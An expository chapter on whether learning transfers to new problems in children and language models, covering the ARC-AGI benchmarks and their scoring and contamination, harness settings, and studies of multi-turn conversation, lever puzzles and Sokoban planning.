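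Putting a picture task into words can give the test-taker information they would otherwise have to notice. A child at the blicket machine has to notice which objects were on it when it lit up, but the written version states this. Dhole accepts that the blicket and Sally-Anne tasks may be better with pictures. Books and websites have also discussed the Sally-Anne task so often that a model may know the answer without working it out, so a correct answer to the written version may show memory rather than reasoning.

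The two small models that Dhole scored were trained on 10 million and 100 million words, and they got 52 and 54 per cent right overall. More training text helped with some tasks and hurt with others. The score rose from 64 to 73 per cent on the blicket questions but fell from 82 to 18 per cent on questions about working out what causes what. Each task had 11 questions, so one answer changes a score by about nine percentage points, and the smaller differences mean little.

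### School-age children in place of younger ones

Premise 3 is about young children, but most of the children in these studies were at school. Stevenson and colleagues' youngest participants were 7, Wang and colleagues' were 6 and Tan and colleagues' were 5. A four-year-old who doesn't know the alphabet could not take the letter-string test. The children who took it had spent years learning about sequences of letters and numbers, so their steady scores show what children can transfer after that schooling.

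Only Chen and colleagues tested children as young as 3, and their 20 questions measured what the children could see. The experiments with rakes and wizards are much closer to the premise. To adapt Chen and Siegler's rake experiment for models, researchers would teach a model one solution, change how the problem looks, and compare the model with an untaught copy. Stevenson and colleagues came closest to this. In their main test, they showed each model its earlier puzzles and answers, but not which answers were right. Without that history, the models generally scored lower, though Gemma and Llama did better on the symbols. Stevenson and colleagues did not make this comparison with children.

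## Tests made of problems nobody has practised: the ARC series

According to premise 4, researchers can measure carry-over in machines as well as in children. This requires problems that were not in a machine's training and that need no knowledge it lacks. In 2019 Chollet published a collection of problems intended to meet both conditions, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), along with his definition of intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he started with Mike Knoop, now calls that collection ARC-AGI-1 and has released two successors. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

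### A puzzle made of coloured squares

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of grids. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People see colours, while a language model receives a digit for each colour. Here is a small puzzle in this format, made up for illustration, in which 0 is the background:

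```
Example 1
0 0 0 0 0 6        0 0 0 0 0 0
0 3 3 3 0 0        0 3 3 3 0 0
0 3 0 3 0 0   →    0 3 6 3 0 0
0 3 3 3 0 0        0 3 3 3 0 0

Example 2
0 0 2 2 2 2        0 0 2 2 2 2
0 0 2 0 0 2   →    0 0 2 4 4 2
0 0 2 2 2 2        0 0 2 2 2 2
4 0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0 0

Test
8 0 0 0 0 0
0 7 7 7 7 0
0 7 0 0 7 0   →    ?
0 7 0 0 7 0
0 7 7 7 7 0
```

The first example fits several rules, such as the loose 6 moving into the hole or every hole filling with 6s. The second example rules out both, because a single loose 4 becomes two 4s and no 6 appears. The simplest remaining rule is that the hole takes the colour of the loose cell, which then disappears. The test answer therefore has 8s in the four cells inside the frame and an empty top left corner.

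A solver has to see the frame as one object and tell inside from outside. Both are part of the core knowledge that children have very early. Solving the puzzle requires no language or school knowledge. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering this rule would not help with the next.

People take about 30 seconds on average to do an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. Two people who tried the original hidden set scored 97 and 98 per cent and between them solved every puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the 2025 competition.

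### How the first two versions wore out

Machines took about five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report on the newest version, recounts the earlier contests. In 2020 the best of 913 teams solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of handwritten operations. In 2024 the winners reached 53.5 per cent with test-time training, in which a neural network adjusts itself to the examples in each puzzle before answering. Language models that answered straight away did poorly throughout, but in late 2024 OpenAI showed much better results with o1 and o3, its first models to reason at length before replying.

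ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It uses the same grid format, but the rules involve several steps, and people need about five minutes per puzzle. At least two untrained people solved each puzzle. The 2025 competition winner, on a small computing budget, scored only 24 per cent.

The best systems now score so high on both versions that the tests can barely separate them. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in July. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), the foundation announced on 4 December that four competition teams had passed 85 per cent on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 per cent.

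The foundation doubts that these scores measure the same thing as the early ones. The usual ARC colour key assigns 3 to green and 6 to magenta. ARC Prize's testing prompt includes neither that key nor the name of the benchmark, yet Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the same numbers for both colours while working on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. The model had evidently seen a good deal of ARC material in training.

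The hidden puzzles had stayed secret, so Gemini had not simply memorised answers. The foundation suspects that it had practised on similar puzzles instead. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles like the public ones, have it solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, almost any new puzzle resembles one the model has practised. The foundation believes this happened with both versions, intentionally or not. The colour key is good evidence that ARC puzzles were in the training data, but we can't tell from it how much of the score they account for.

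### Games without instructions

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 with a new format of 135 small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

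In a game labelled cd82, for example, one action turns a container and another dips it in paint. The player wins a level by using these actions to reproduce a pattern shown in the top left corner. A person typically tries the actions to see what changes, notices the pattern, guesses that it is the target and tries to copy it. The first level is deliberately easy, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced.

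The designers tried to make previous knowledge useless, except for core knowledge about objects, shapes, simple physics and agents with goals. They allowed no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and did not use green to mean "go". To keep the games varied, they considered two games too alike if one program could solve both and was no more than half the combined length of two separate solutions. Apart from the opening levels, a player pressing keys at random should win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

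Of the games, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and used to test commercial models over the internet, and 55 are for the annual competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so practising on the public set should help less than it did with the older puzzles. The foundation never counts scores on the public games. To show why, it published a program that gets 100 per cent on them by replaying moves that people made.

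### What the human baseline means

To find out how well people do on the games, the foundation invited 486 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. They tried 414 candidate games in 90-minute sessions and earned at least $115, plus $5 for each game they solved. Half of the attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes.

ARC Prize (2026) launched the benchmark with the line "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept the game if at least two of them finished every level at the first attempt. Games that nearly everyone failed went back to their developers. The human score of 100% therefore follows from the selection and means only that some ordinary people can finish each game. The average participant would not have finished them all.

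A machine's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among participants who completed it. The basic formula is

`level score = (human actions ÷ machine actions)²`

If people need 10 actions to complete a level and the machine needs 20, the machine scores 25 per cent for that level. At 50 actions it would score 4 per cent, and the foundation stops the run there. A machine that beats the human baseline scores only slightly more than full marks, so one lucky shortcut can't make up for failures elsewhere. Only moves in the game count as actions, so reasoning between moves doesn't lower the score.

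Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 15. A machine that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 per cent. If it takes twice as many actions as people on those levels, it scores 10 per cent.

Counting actions puts part of Chollet's definition into practice. The definition measures skill relative to prior knowledge and experience, and the number of actions stands for experience. The foundation can't count prior knowledge, so it tries to design games in which only core knowledge helps. The quality of the measurement depends on how well the games do this.

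### Below 1 per cent

On ARC-AGI-3, a machine that matched people on the first level of every five-level game, and got no further, would score almost 7 per cent. The best commercial models scored far less when the test came out, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.50 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40, GPT-5.4 at 0.20 and Grok 4.20 at 0.10.

The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. The foundation's staff reviewed 160 recorded games and the models' reasoning, using AI agents to look for mistakes and checking the findings by hand. GPT-5.5's reasoning was not visible in the scored runs, so they used separate runs designed to make it explain its reasoning.

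The most common failure was to identify what an action did but not how to use it to reach the goal. In cd82, by its fourth step, Opus 4.7 had identified an action that turned the container, and by its sixth, another that dipped the paint. It never combined them to copy the pattern, and scored zero.

The models also mistook the games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated one game as Breakout because of how it looked, and wasted its actions on Breakout tactics. Like the models that gave a five-legged cat four legs, it applied what it already knew too readily.

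A model could win a level without understanding it. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions despite wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing shapes into matching places, but Opus kept relying on its theory of clicks and never recovered. This is the clearest failure of transfer of the three, because the second level differed only modestly from the first.

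Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a theory and stuck to it even when the theory was wrong, whereas GPT-5.5 often produced the right idea and then failed to act on it. In a game built on mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi as possible explanations.

### What the model is allowed to remember

By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2 per cent. OpenAI found its model's score implausibly low because Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and had finished the game *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, what it can remember and which tools it has during a test.

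Models like Sol reason in hidden text before they reply. ARC Prize's standard harness passes the visible reply on to the next turn but discards the hidden reasoning after every action, so the model loses anything it worked out but didn't include in its reply.

OpenAI turned on two settings available to any programmer who uses its models. One keeps the hidden reasoning from turn to turn. The other, compaction, summarises the older part of a long conversation instead of cutting it off. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of cd82. With the two settings, Sol completed all six levels.

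The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's new figure for Sol, 38.3 per cent, with the official 7.8 per cent. The two figures probably don't come from the same games, because they differ almost fivefold and OpenAI reports a threefold gain in its own title.

The foundation had good reason to be wary of special harnesses. In an earlier trial, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0 with or without the harness. Such a harness contains some of its designers' knowledge of the games, so a high score partly measures how clever the designers were.

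OpenAI's settings contain no knowledge of the benchmark, and Chollet accepted that distinction. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that are available to every customer. He thought it acceptable for providers to use different settings if the settings and costs were published. ARC Prize now reports two scores, one from the standard harness and one from a "provider adapter" that uses the model maker's own memory features.

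| Model (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, at launch | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December | 81.2% | – |

The December figures come from Faisal's report of the foundation's results. Even without the adapter, the best score rose from half a per cent to 81 per cent in about nine months.

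### GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the model that made the largest gain. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness at maximum reasoning effort. With the adapter, it scored 99.9 per cent at a lower effort setting, and the run cost about $7,000 less. On the games it solved with both harnesses, it used roughly half as many tokens with the adapter and finished more than three times as fast.

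Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that in ARC Prize's table Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness at maximum reasoning effort. Constantin also notes that many reports, including some from The Next Web, which published the article, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7 against 7.8.

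Constantin is right about the comparison, but the article's title overstates the case. The adapter gave Astra no information about the games but let it keep a record of what it had already seen and thought, which every human participant could do without special software. The adapter score is therefore fairer for comparing a machine with people. The standard score measures the narrower skill of choosing what is worth writing down. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should succeed under the standard conditions too.

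Astra's notes help to explain its success. It wrote each game in a compact notation of its own, something like algebra. In a game with parts that grow and shrink, it planned a series of moves as `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, where 8 and 10 stand for the colours of the parts. In another, `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west` records the turn, the player's position, that it was carrying nothing and the direction it faced. With the rules in this form, the model could work out the result of a move before making it. Opus 4.7 had lacked this in cd82, where it knew what each action did but had no plan connecting them. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 had already translated games into algebraic notation in July and written its own equations for reflections.

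In a separate trial, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way, then added one to fight and one to predict patrols, and finally one to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats this result separately because the human participants had neither a scratch pad nor a way to run code.

Astra also learned the games in fewer moves than people did. In the adapter run at maximum effort, which scored 98.6 per cent, it beat the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and used 51.7 per cent fewer actions on average. The foundation had guessed that machines would eventually solve the games but would need many more tries than people. It now finds that a leading model either fails to understand a game or understands it and plays about as efficiently as a person.

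That run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid human participants roughly $13 for each game they tried. The score does not include cost, in line with Chollet's definition, which counts the practice a learner needs but not the effort it spends thinking.

### Why ARC Prize did not call it general intelligence

When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, and it repeated this for Astra. The games are deterministic, so the same move in the same situation always has the same result. They are also closed-ended, because a designer has fixed the rules and the goal in advance and the game shows when the player has reached it. A travel agent has a much looser problem when a customer will fly anywhere warm, provided her sister can get there on the same day. The customer may change her mind halfway through,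 and the agent gets no automatic signal that the problem is solved.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims made for language models, responded within hours of the release in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He calls the model a genuine advance by several accounts, but disputes a suggestion by OpenAI's Greg Brockman that it is AGI. Marcus had argued for nearly a decade that AI systems need symbolic models of the world, meaning explicit rules they can manipulate, and he found Astra's notation "*extraordinarily* vindicating".

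He mainly questions how robust the ability is. He expects the model to perform best where answers can be checked, and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC-AGI-3 can't settle that, because its games signal when a level is over, which makes the answers checkable. He also complained that enthusiasts had early access to the model and sceptics did not. He labelled the post very tentative, and it gives no examples of Astra failing. Someone would have to test his prediction on other tasks.

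### Does the standard move whenever a machine meets it?

People often complain that critics replace each test of machine intelligence as soon as a machine passes it, asking for music once machines can chat and calculus once they can compose. The ARC series looks like a good example. A harder version has replaced each earlier one, and Faisal reports that the foundation is planning ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. The *ARC-AGI-3* report concedes that the gap it measures is by definition a moving target.

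ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* gives the foundation's design rule as "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI", which strengthens the complaint. If designers choose tasks that people can do and machines can't, machines will do badly on every new version, whatever else they can do. Someone could just as well collect tasks that are easy for machines and hard for people, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers, and conclude that people lack general intelligence.

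The best reply, from the debate over Stuart Armstrong's school inspector, is that only a pattern of failures that people don't show should count against a machine, since every person fails at something. Many people have no ear for music or can't paint, but someone who failed at every item on a long and varied list would be very unusual. The list has to be varied because many people could fail at everything on a list of purely artistic tasks.

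In the spring of 2026, the leading models had an inhuman pattern of abilities. They could write working software but seldom got past the opening levels of games that members of the public learned in a few minutes. By September, Astra no longer showed this pattern on these games. Anyone who relies on the reply has to accept the September result too, and can't keep citing the spring scores.

The reply also implies that the series could end, once designers can no longer find tasks that ordinary people can do without training and machines can't. ARC-AGI-4 may depart from this idea. Faisal describes its target as an "invention gap", meaning tasks that call for new ideas instead of the use of known ones. Many people would struggle with those too. If most of the public failed such a test, failing it would not set a machine apart from ordinary people, and the complaint about moving standards would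 be justified.

### Can a novelty test escape being trained for?

Keeping the questions secret stops a machine from memorising the answers but not from practising on imitations, and the colour key suggests that secrecy was not enough for the first two versions. ARC-AGI-3 is better protected, because its hidden games deliberately differ from the public ones. The foundation also tries to discount systems prepared specially for the benchmark. But to test a commercial model on the semi-private games, it has to send them to the provider's servers, and it acknowledges a small risk of leaks. Outsiders also can't check what a company trained its model on, so nobody outside OpenAI can say for certain how much Astra had practised on similar games.

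The competitions show how much preparation for one format can achieve. Faisal mentions a network of only 76 million parameters (adjustable numbers), trained from scratch, that scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The winner a year earlier scored 24 per cent on the hidden set. Such a small network is unlikely to be good at anything else, which makes it the sort of system the benchmark was meant to expose.

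Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a more mixed case, a system that runs an open language model, shrunk to fit on limited hardware, without internet access. While playing an ARC-AGI-3 game, it tries a few actions at a time and records in files which rules it has confirmed or ruled out. It scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder did not train it on the test games, and it works out each one by experiment. But a person who knew the benchmark designed this routine of guessing, testing and keeping notes, and one of the final entries had further training on recordings of such agents at work. The foundation would put a system like this on its separate community leaderboard.

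A test result can still be useful when a system has trained for the test. A child who has played a hundred board games will learn the next one faster, and people would say she had become good at learning board games. If the hidden games are varied enough, the only practice that helps may be practice at working out unfamiliar games, which is close to what the foundation wants to measure. A score can't show whether that skill extends beyond coloured grids with five keys. Researchers have to change the format to find out, and developers can then start practising on the new one.

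A test of this kind therefore becomes less informative with use. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years and ARC-AGI-3 about six months, at least for models with the adapter. A score from the first weeks after release is better evidence of carry-over than the same score a year later, when developers have had time to prepare. So the foundation has to keep replacing its tests, even if nobody is trying to deny machines credit.

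## Whether language-model systems are narrow or general

Most people use language models through a text box, as they once used scripted chatbots. A scripted chatbot fails when a user types something its author did not foresee, and it can do nothing outside its dialogue. A chatbot built on a language model has neither limitation, though it has other weaknesses. Researchers disagree about whether this amounts to general intelligence.

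### How a language model writes a reply

ELIZA looks for a keyword in the user's sentence, and a task chatbot assigns the sentence to an intent. Both then return something that a person wrote beforehand. A language model has no stored replies. It builds a reply token by token, in a loop:

1. It takes in the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, as one long sequence of tokens.
2. It calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary as a possible next one. It then converts the scores to probabilities, usually with the same formula as an intent classifier.
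3. The software picks one of the more probable tokens and adds it to the sequence.
4. The model repeats the calculation on the longer sequence until it produces a token that marks the end of the reply.

ELIZA could not answer "Add seven to five" because the sentence contains none of its keywords. A language model doesn't look up keywords, so it can't fail in this way. For the traveller who wants to meet her sister anywhere warm, a model connected to a flight search can list warm places, look up flights from both cities and compare the arrival dates, although nobody wrote that procedure for it.

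Without a list of patterns, it is also harder to tell what a model can and can't do, because it can write a fluent reply whether or not the request resembles anything in its training data. Developers can train it to say "I don't know" more often, but the in-car assistants that invented an answer when a tool was missing show that such training doesn't always work.

A test of AI detectors shows how differently the two kinds of chatbot produce text. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programs could tell which of two transcripts from Jones and Bergen's games had the human witness. GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on statistical patterns in language models' writing, was right on at least 86 per cent of pairs overall but only 59 per cent of those with ELIZA. ELIZA's words come from its author's templates and from the user, so they lack those patterns.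 GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the conversations to judge them, identified ELIZA every time.

### One system for many jobs

Weizenbaum had to write a new script for each new kind of conversation, whereas developers can give a language model a new job by describing it. In 2025 tests, one model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, wrote correct Python functions 97 per cent of the time, correct database queries 93 per cent, correct commands to other software 95 per cent and correct answers to school maths problems 92 per cent. For each job it received only a short instruction and any material it needed, such as a description of the database.

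Two achievements of 2026 are further from conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, and GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in about half as many moves as people. The proof is especially good evidence of carry-over because the problem was unsolved, so the training data could not have contained a solution. The training data certainly covered the methods of graph theory, but any mathematician who works on such a problem has studied them too.

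These models are therefore not narrow. But a general system must also perform competently across the range, and in several experiments fairly ordinary changes made a model's performance drop.

### One request in five messages

One such change is to give the model the same request a little at a time. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took requests from existing benchmarks and divided each into pieces. One of them is a maths problem about Jay, who is making snowballs:

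| Message | What the user adds | Best answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight | Impossible to say |
| 2 | The fight is with his sister | Impossible to say |
| 3 | He can make 20 snowballs an hour | Impossible to say |
| 4 | He wants 60 | 3 hours, if he loses none |
| 5 | Two melt every 15 minutes | 5 hours |

If Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and loses two every 15 minutes, he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours to reach 60. A model usually gets this right when it receives all the information in one message.

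The experiment covered 600 requests of six kinds, including the four that GPT-4.1 did well on, writing captions for tables, and summarising about twenty documents. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap language model, played the user. It revealed at most one piece of the request per message, phrased to fit the conversation. The conversation ended when the model under test gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to add. Laban and colleagues ran each request ten times with each of 15 models, and the experiment included more than 200,000 conversations in total.

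When models received a request in pieces over several messages, they scored on average 39 per cent lower than when they received it all at once. GPT-4.1's score on database queries fell from 93 to 46 per cent. The models kept about 95 per cent of their performance when they received the same pieces as a list in a single message, so rewording doesn't explain the loss. The rules were fairly generous, since a model could make several attempts and the user always supplied all the information by the end.

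Across ten runs of each request, the best runs got only 16 per cent worse, but the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. Good and bad runs of the same request typically differed by 50 points out of 100. The models could often still solve the problem, but much less reliably. The same was true of GPT-5 as an in-car assistant.

Laban and colleagues attribute much of the drop to premature answers. A model may invent a number of snowballs so it can answer early, or say "3 hours" after the fourth message, and then build on that answer instead of starting again. Models that reason before replying, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tend to contain more assumptions. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two messages were enough to cause the problem.

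Reminders helped only partly. When the user finished by repeating every piece of the request in one message, GPT-4o's score on the four kinds of task tested rose from 59 to 77, compared with 93 when it received a single complete request.

### Newer models in long conversations

The effect is smaller in newer models but hasn't gone away. In September, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on the same six kinds of task in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. All five models scored lower when the request came in pieces. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100, the older GPT-4o lost 19.3 and Qwen3-14B lost 22.4. The study limited each reply to 1,000 tokens, which may have held back models that reason at length.

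Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested ten models that could search a collection of documents. They used 750 questions that require combining facts from several documents, and simulated 1.5 million conversations. When the user gave a question in pieces, answers were on average 11.7 per cent worse than when the user asked the complete question at once, even if the search used everything the user had said so far. Part of the loss came from searches that missed relevant documents because the pieces were worded differently from the original question. But the models still did worse in conversation when the search found every relevant document in both conditions.

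One of the ten, Google's Gemma-4-31B, lost only 0.7 points out of 100, while the stronger GPT-5.6 Luna lost 5.4. But Gemma's results varied almost twice as much from run to run as they had with complete questions.

Earlier conversation can make a model's reply worse even when the user's request is complete. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TurnWise*, placed complete requests at the end of conversations on related subjects, in which GPT-4 had written the earlier replies. GPT-4.1 then compared each model's reply with the same model's reply to the request alone. If the conversation made no difference, each reply would win half the time. The reply given in conversation won 40.2 per cent of the time for GPT-5 Chat and 47.6 per cent for GPT-5.2, but 53.2 per cent for the small Qwen 3 8B.

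Evidence from real users points the same way but is harder to interpret. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses patients' own questions and follow-ups, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 by the third. The follow-up questions may have been harder, and this comparison doesn't separate the effect of harder questions from the effect of the conversation.

### Is it a misunderstanding or a lack of ability?

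Li and colleagues tested how much a model's own earlier replies mislead it by replacing each reply with the word "Acknowledged" and having the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a definite right answer, 303 of 595 failures became successes, but 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Removing the replies helped greatly with commands to other software but hurt programming, perhaps because an earlier draft of the code is useful. Some of the changes must be due to chance, since a model often gives a different answer on a second try. But in 40 selected conversations with Qwen3-14B, removing the replies helped much more than having the model answer again with the conversation unchanged.

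Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models do not lack ability at all. They divide success into two steps, working out what the user intends and then doing it:

`P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation)`

The sum covers everything the user might have intended. Suppose a model understands the snowball problem in only 65 per cent of conversations, solves it 95 per cent of the time when it understands it, and is always wrong when it doesn't. It will then succeed about 62 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.65), even though its arithmetic is no worse.

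Liu and colleagues think the second factor falls in conversation because users express themselves in fragments, and the model fills the gaps with what an average user would want. It may treat a user's correction as approval of its last answer. They conclude that larger models and better training alone can't solve the problem, and they propose a separate model that rewrites the conversation as one complete instruction.

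The division into two steps fits Laban's finding that the same pieces cause little trouble when they arrive in one message. The pessimism about training fits the evidence less well. By the last message of Laban's conversations, the user has supplied everything the model needs. Graf and colleagues raised the score of a small model, Olmo 3 7B, on their comparison from 30.1 to 42.9 per cent by adding 10,000 artificial conversations to its training, though it then did worse on a test of following instructions. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, trained models to keep a short running memory in place of the full conversation. Although the training used only school maths problems split into pieces, the models also improved on harder maths and on questions about long documents.

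Even if Liu and colleagues are right about the cause, much of a travel agent's job is working out what someone wants from several messages, so doing it badly is a lack of competence. It also looks like incomplete near transfer. The models could solve a problem given as a single full request, the form they mostly trained on, but only partly carried that ability over to the same problem in another form. However, the experiments included no people, who may also be slow to give up an answer like "3 hours" once they have worked it out. Nobody has measured how often that happens on these tasks.

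### Seven levers and a door

Xiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more directly in *Grounding Before Generalizing*. They gave four models a task that Edmonds and colleagues had given 80 people in 2018, which allows a comparison with human results. A virtual room has seven levers and a locked door, and each attempt consists of pushing two levers and then trying the door. Three sequences open it, and the player has 30 attempts to find all three.

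The sequences follow one of two hidden patterns. In one, a particular lever must come first, and any of three others can follow. In the other, any of three levers can come first, but the same lever must always follow. A player who has worked out the pattern in one room can use it in another, where the levers have different positions and colours.

In a single room, the models did well. People found all three sequences 65 per cent of the time and needed 20.7 attempts on average. Gemini 3 Flash, working from text, always found them, in an average of 9.1 attempts. Xiang and colleagues then gave the models a written list of the solutions to a different room with the same pattern. The human figures come from people who had experience with an earlier room.

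| Test-taker | Average attempts, no earlier room | Average attempts, with an earlier room |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | 13.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.7 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.1 | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 |

Among the models, only Gemini's improvement was statistically significant. People found their first sequence in a new room in 5.0 attempts, down from 9.0, so the earlier room helped them from the start. None of the models found the first sequence significantly faster, but Gemini and DeepSeek found the second one faster, after they had already opened the door once in the new room.

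Xiang and colleagues conclude that people and models differ qualitatively: people carry an abstract pattern into a new situation, whereas a model has to connect the pattern to the new levers through experience before it can use it. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one task, and one of their results weakens it. Gemini found its first sequence in 4.75 attempts with no earlier room, fewer than people needed after an earlier room, so it had much less scope to improve. This objection doesn't apply to Claude, which needed 7.2 attempts and did not significantly improve on that.

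The models' instructions included the earlier solutions. This was a kind of hint, which most of Gick and Holyoak's students needed, but the models still made little use of the solutions at first. All four models are older than those that did best on ARC-AGI-3, so the result may not hold for the newest systems.

Like the children's picture puzzles, the task was harder for most models when they had to rely on images. Where rooms had the first pattern, GPT-5.2 found all three sequences in 100 per cent of rooms when it worked from text and in 39 per cent when it saw only pictures.

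### Longer plans

*Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 225 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a grid onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The levels had one to three boxes, and the models received each board both as a picture and as a grid of text, so errors in seeing the board could be separated from errors in planning.

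When the models had to write a whole plan in one reply from a picture, GPT-6.1 solved 62 per cent of the levels and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 82 per cent. Giving them the levels as text instead changed these rates by less than five points. GPT-6.1's success rate fell from 78.7 per cent with one box to 45.3 per cent with three. Both models could nearly always name what was on the board and predict the effect of a move, so their errors came mainly from planning. When they could make up to three moves at a time and look at the board again, GPT-6.1 solved 81 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 87 per cent. Almost all the remaining failures ended in an irreversible push.

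Zhang and colleagues didn't test people, many of whom find three-box puzzles difficult. A simple search program produced the solutions to their computer-generated levels, and a model that could write and run such a program would probably solve far more of them. GPT-6 Astra did something similar for a maze in an ARC-AGI-3 game. The experiment therefore measures how far a model can plan within its own reply, which is only part of what a system with tools can do.

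Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small open model, often misread which row and column an object was in. Zhang and colleagues trained only its vision component, on 20,000 exercises in reading boards. Its success at Sokoban with repeated looks at the board rose from 5.8 to 20.4 per cent. The skill of reading a grid also carried over to mazes, which it had not trained on, and its success at planning a whole route through one rose from 13.8 to 67.1 per cent. When they trained the same model on complete Sokoban solutions, it memorised them but couldn't apply them to new levels, and its success on text boards fell from 32.4 to 18.7 per cent.

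### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

In February 2026, *Nature* published a Comment by four researchers at UC San Diego who think current language models already have general intelligence. They are Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher; Mikhail Belkin, a computer scientist; Leon Bergen (not the Bergen of Jones and Bergen), who works on language and computing; and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. Their essay is the clearest statement of that view.

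Johnson, who wrote about the essay for the university, explains that its standard for general intelligence requires both breadth, meaning ability in many areas such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance in those areas. The standard compares machines with individual people, so it doesn't require perfection or mastery of everything, which no person has. A machine also doesn't have to work like a human brain or exceed human ability.

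They rank the evidence in three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold medals at international olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries. In their view, the best models had reached the first two tiers, and few people ever reach the third.

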